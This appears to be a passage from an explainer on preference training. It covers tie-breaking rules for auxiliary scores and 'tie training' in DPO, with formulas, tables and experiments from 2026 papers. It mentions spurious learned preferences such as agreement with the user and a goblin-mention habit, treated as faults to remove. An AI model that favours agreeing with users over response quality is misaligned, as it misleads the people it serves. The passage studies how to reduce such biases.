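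Breaking ties at random suits choices that affect people with equal claims. It works badly when the answers have to stay consistent over time, as in the cell simulations that jumped between solutions. In language-model training, adding random scores can bias the model towards whatever it already does most, because of clipping.

Another option is to ignore small differences in the auxiliary score, which keeps noise from determining the outcome but can create inconsistencies. Suppose differences of less than 1 don't count, and three responses score 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. Rounding the scores avoids this problem but can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If the program rounds to whole numbers, 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1, and normalization then scales this difference to full size. It may be safer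 to skip whole groups whose rewards hardly vary, as Sun and colleagues suggested. With any of these methods, some responses remain tied, and which of them the model produces depends on its existing habits.

### Tie training

All these measures change the objective or the rule for choosing. Tie training instead teaches the model to be indifferent to a feature that shouldn't matter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues developed it for models that learn from comparisons (*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, 2026).

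They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled as preferred. For responses A and B, the model's margin is

m = β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

where π is the probability the model gives a response, π₀ is the probability given by a fixed reference model, and β is a positive constant. A positive margin means that training has shifted the model towards A. If A is the preferred response, the loss is

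−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

so training pushes the margin up.

Spurious features tend to accompany better responses in the training data without making them better. They might include length or agreement with the user. Moya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, DPO generally gives spurious features some weight, either because the preferred responses have more of the feature on average or because the feature is correlated with one that matters. The feature then acts as an auxiliary term, much like an image reward model's bias towards strong colors. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it contains the same correlations.

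The remedy is to add pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and to label one of each pair as preferred at random. The loss function stays the same. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tied pair is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The average loss on a tied pair is lowest when the margin m is zero. Suppose the model gives the longer response a margin of 2. Its loss is 0.13 if the label agrees and 2.13 if it disagrees, which averages 1.13 when both labels are equally likely. With no preference, the loss would be 0.69 either way, so training reduces the margin. The features that matter are equal in both responses, so the pair doesn't directly change their weights.

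The main theorem compares training on ordinary pairs alone with training on a mixture of ordinary pairs and ties. It shows that spurious features contribute no more to the variation in the model's margins with the mixture than without it, and strictly less if the ties differ in features the model relies on. In the simplest case, the theorem gives a formula. Let p be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, v the average squared difference in each spurious feature among ordinary pairs, and t the same quantity among ties. The spurious weights then shrink to at most

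pv / (pv + (1 − p)t)

of their former size.

| Share of ties | Weight left if t = v | Weight left if t = 5v |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 25% | 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

Each tied pair helps more when its two options differ more in the spurious feature. In experiments on linear models with t = 5v, the weights shrank by the amount the formula predicts.

The proof assumes that the model's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features and that its margins stay small. It also needs a stability condition, which excludes sets of ties that would strengthen the overall push towards spurious features through their correlations with the features that matter. The condition holds automatically if there are no such correlations. The simple formula also assumes that the spurious features all vary equally and independently.

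Neural networks don't meet these assumptions, so Moya and colleagues tested whether the method still works. In one experiment, they reversed the spurious correlations after training, so features that had appeared with better options now appeared with worse ones. A small network trained on ordinary pairs chose correctly only about 25 percent of the time, and more data didn't improve this. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70 percent. The benefit appeared only with a large enough training set.

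They also trained a small language model to recommend one of two hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details were correlated with quality in the training data.

| Spurious correlations in the test | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
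| Absent | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

The gain is large, and performance did not drop on the original kind of data. But the researchers made up the hotels themselves and knew exactly which details were irrelevant. The pairs they used were only nearly equal in quality, which is encouraging because exact ties are hard to find in practice. They have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

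### Choosing the ties

Ties vary widely in how much they help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) shows that a tie does nothing if the model is already indifferent between its two responses. A tie can even increase the model's reliance on spurious features, because training may offset a lower weight on one feature with a higher weight on another. Ties also overlap, so the second of two similar ties helps less than the first.

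Their simplest selection rule is to train on the ordinary pairs first, measure the model's margin on every available tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. With 500 ties on a version of the hotel task, this gave 92.1 percent accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6 percent for ties chosen at random, and 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In a second task, the safer of two responses was always the better one, and the number of emojis was irrelevant. The rule reached 68.4 percent there, compared with 59.3 percent for random ties.

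The same idea provides a test that needs no retraining. The designer sets aside some tied pairs, calculates the model's margin on each and averages the squares. The order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary, so without squaring, positive and negative margins could cancel. Margins of 2, −2 and 0 average to zero, which would suggest indifference, but their squares average 2.67. If the pairs differ only in whether an explanation mentions a goblin, a high result shows that training has changed the model's preference about mentioning goblins, but not which reward caused the change.

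Both the test and the training depend on pairs that really are equally good. Moya and colleagues assume that a pool of ties exists and leave open how to build one reliably and how many ties to use. A rater who slightly favors longer answers will tend to judge a long, mediocre answer equal to a short, good one. Training on such ties would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

Tie training also leaves any auxiliary reward in place. If a developer keeps rewarding goblins in a later stage of training, the preference can come back, so the developer has to remove that reward first. The margin measures change from the reference model. If the developer uses the current model, which already favors goblins, as the reference and starts training from it, every margin starts at zero and tie training has nothing to correct. To undo a habit that persists after its reward is gone, the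 developer has to use a reference model from before the habit began.
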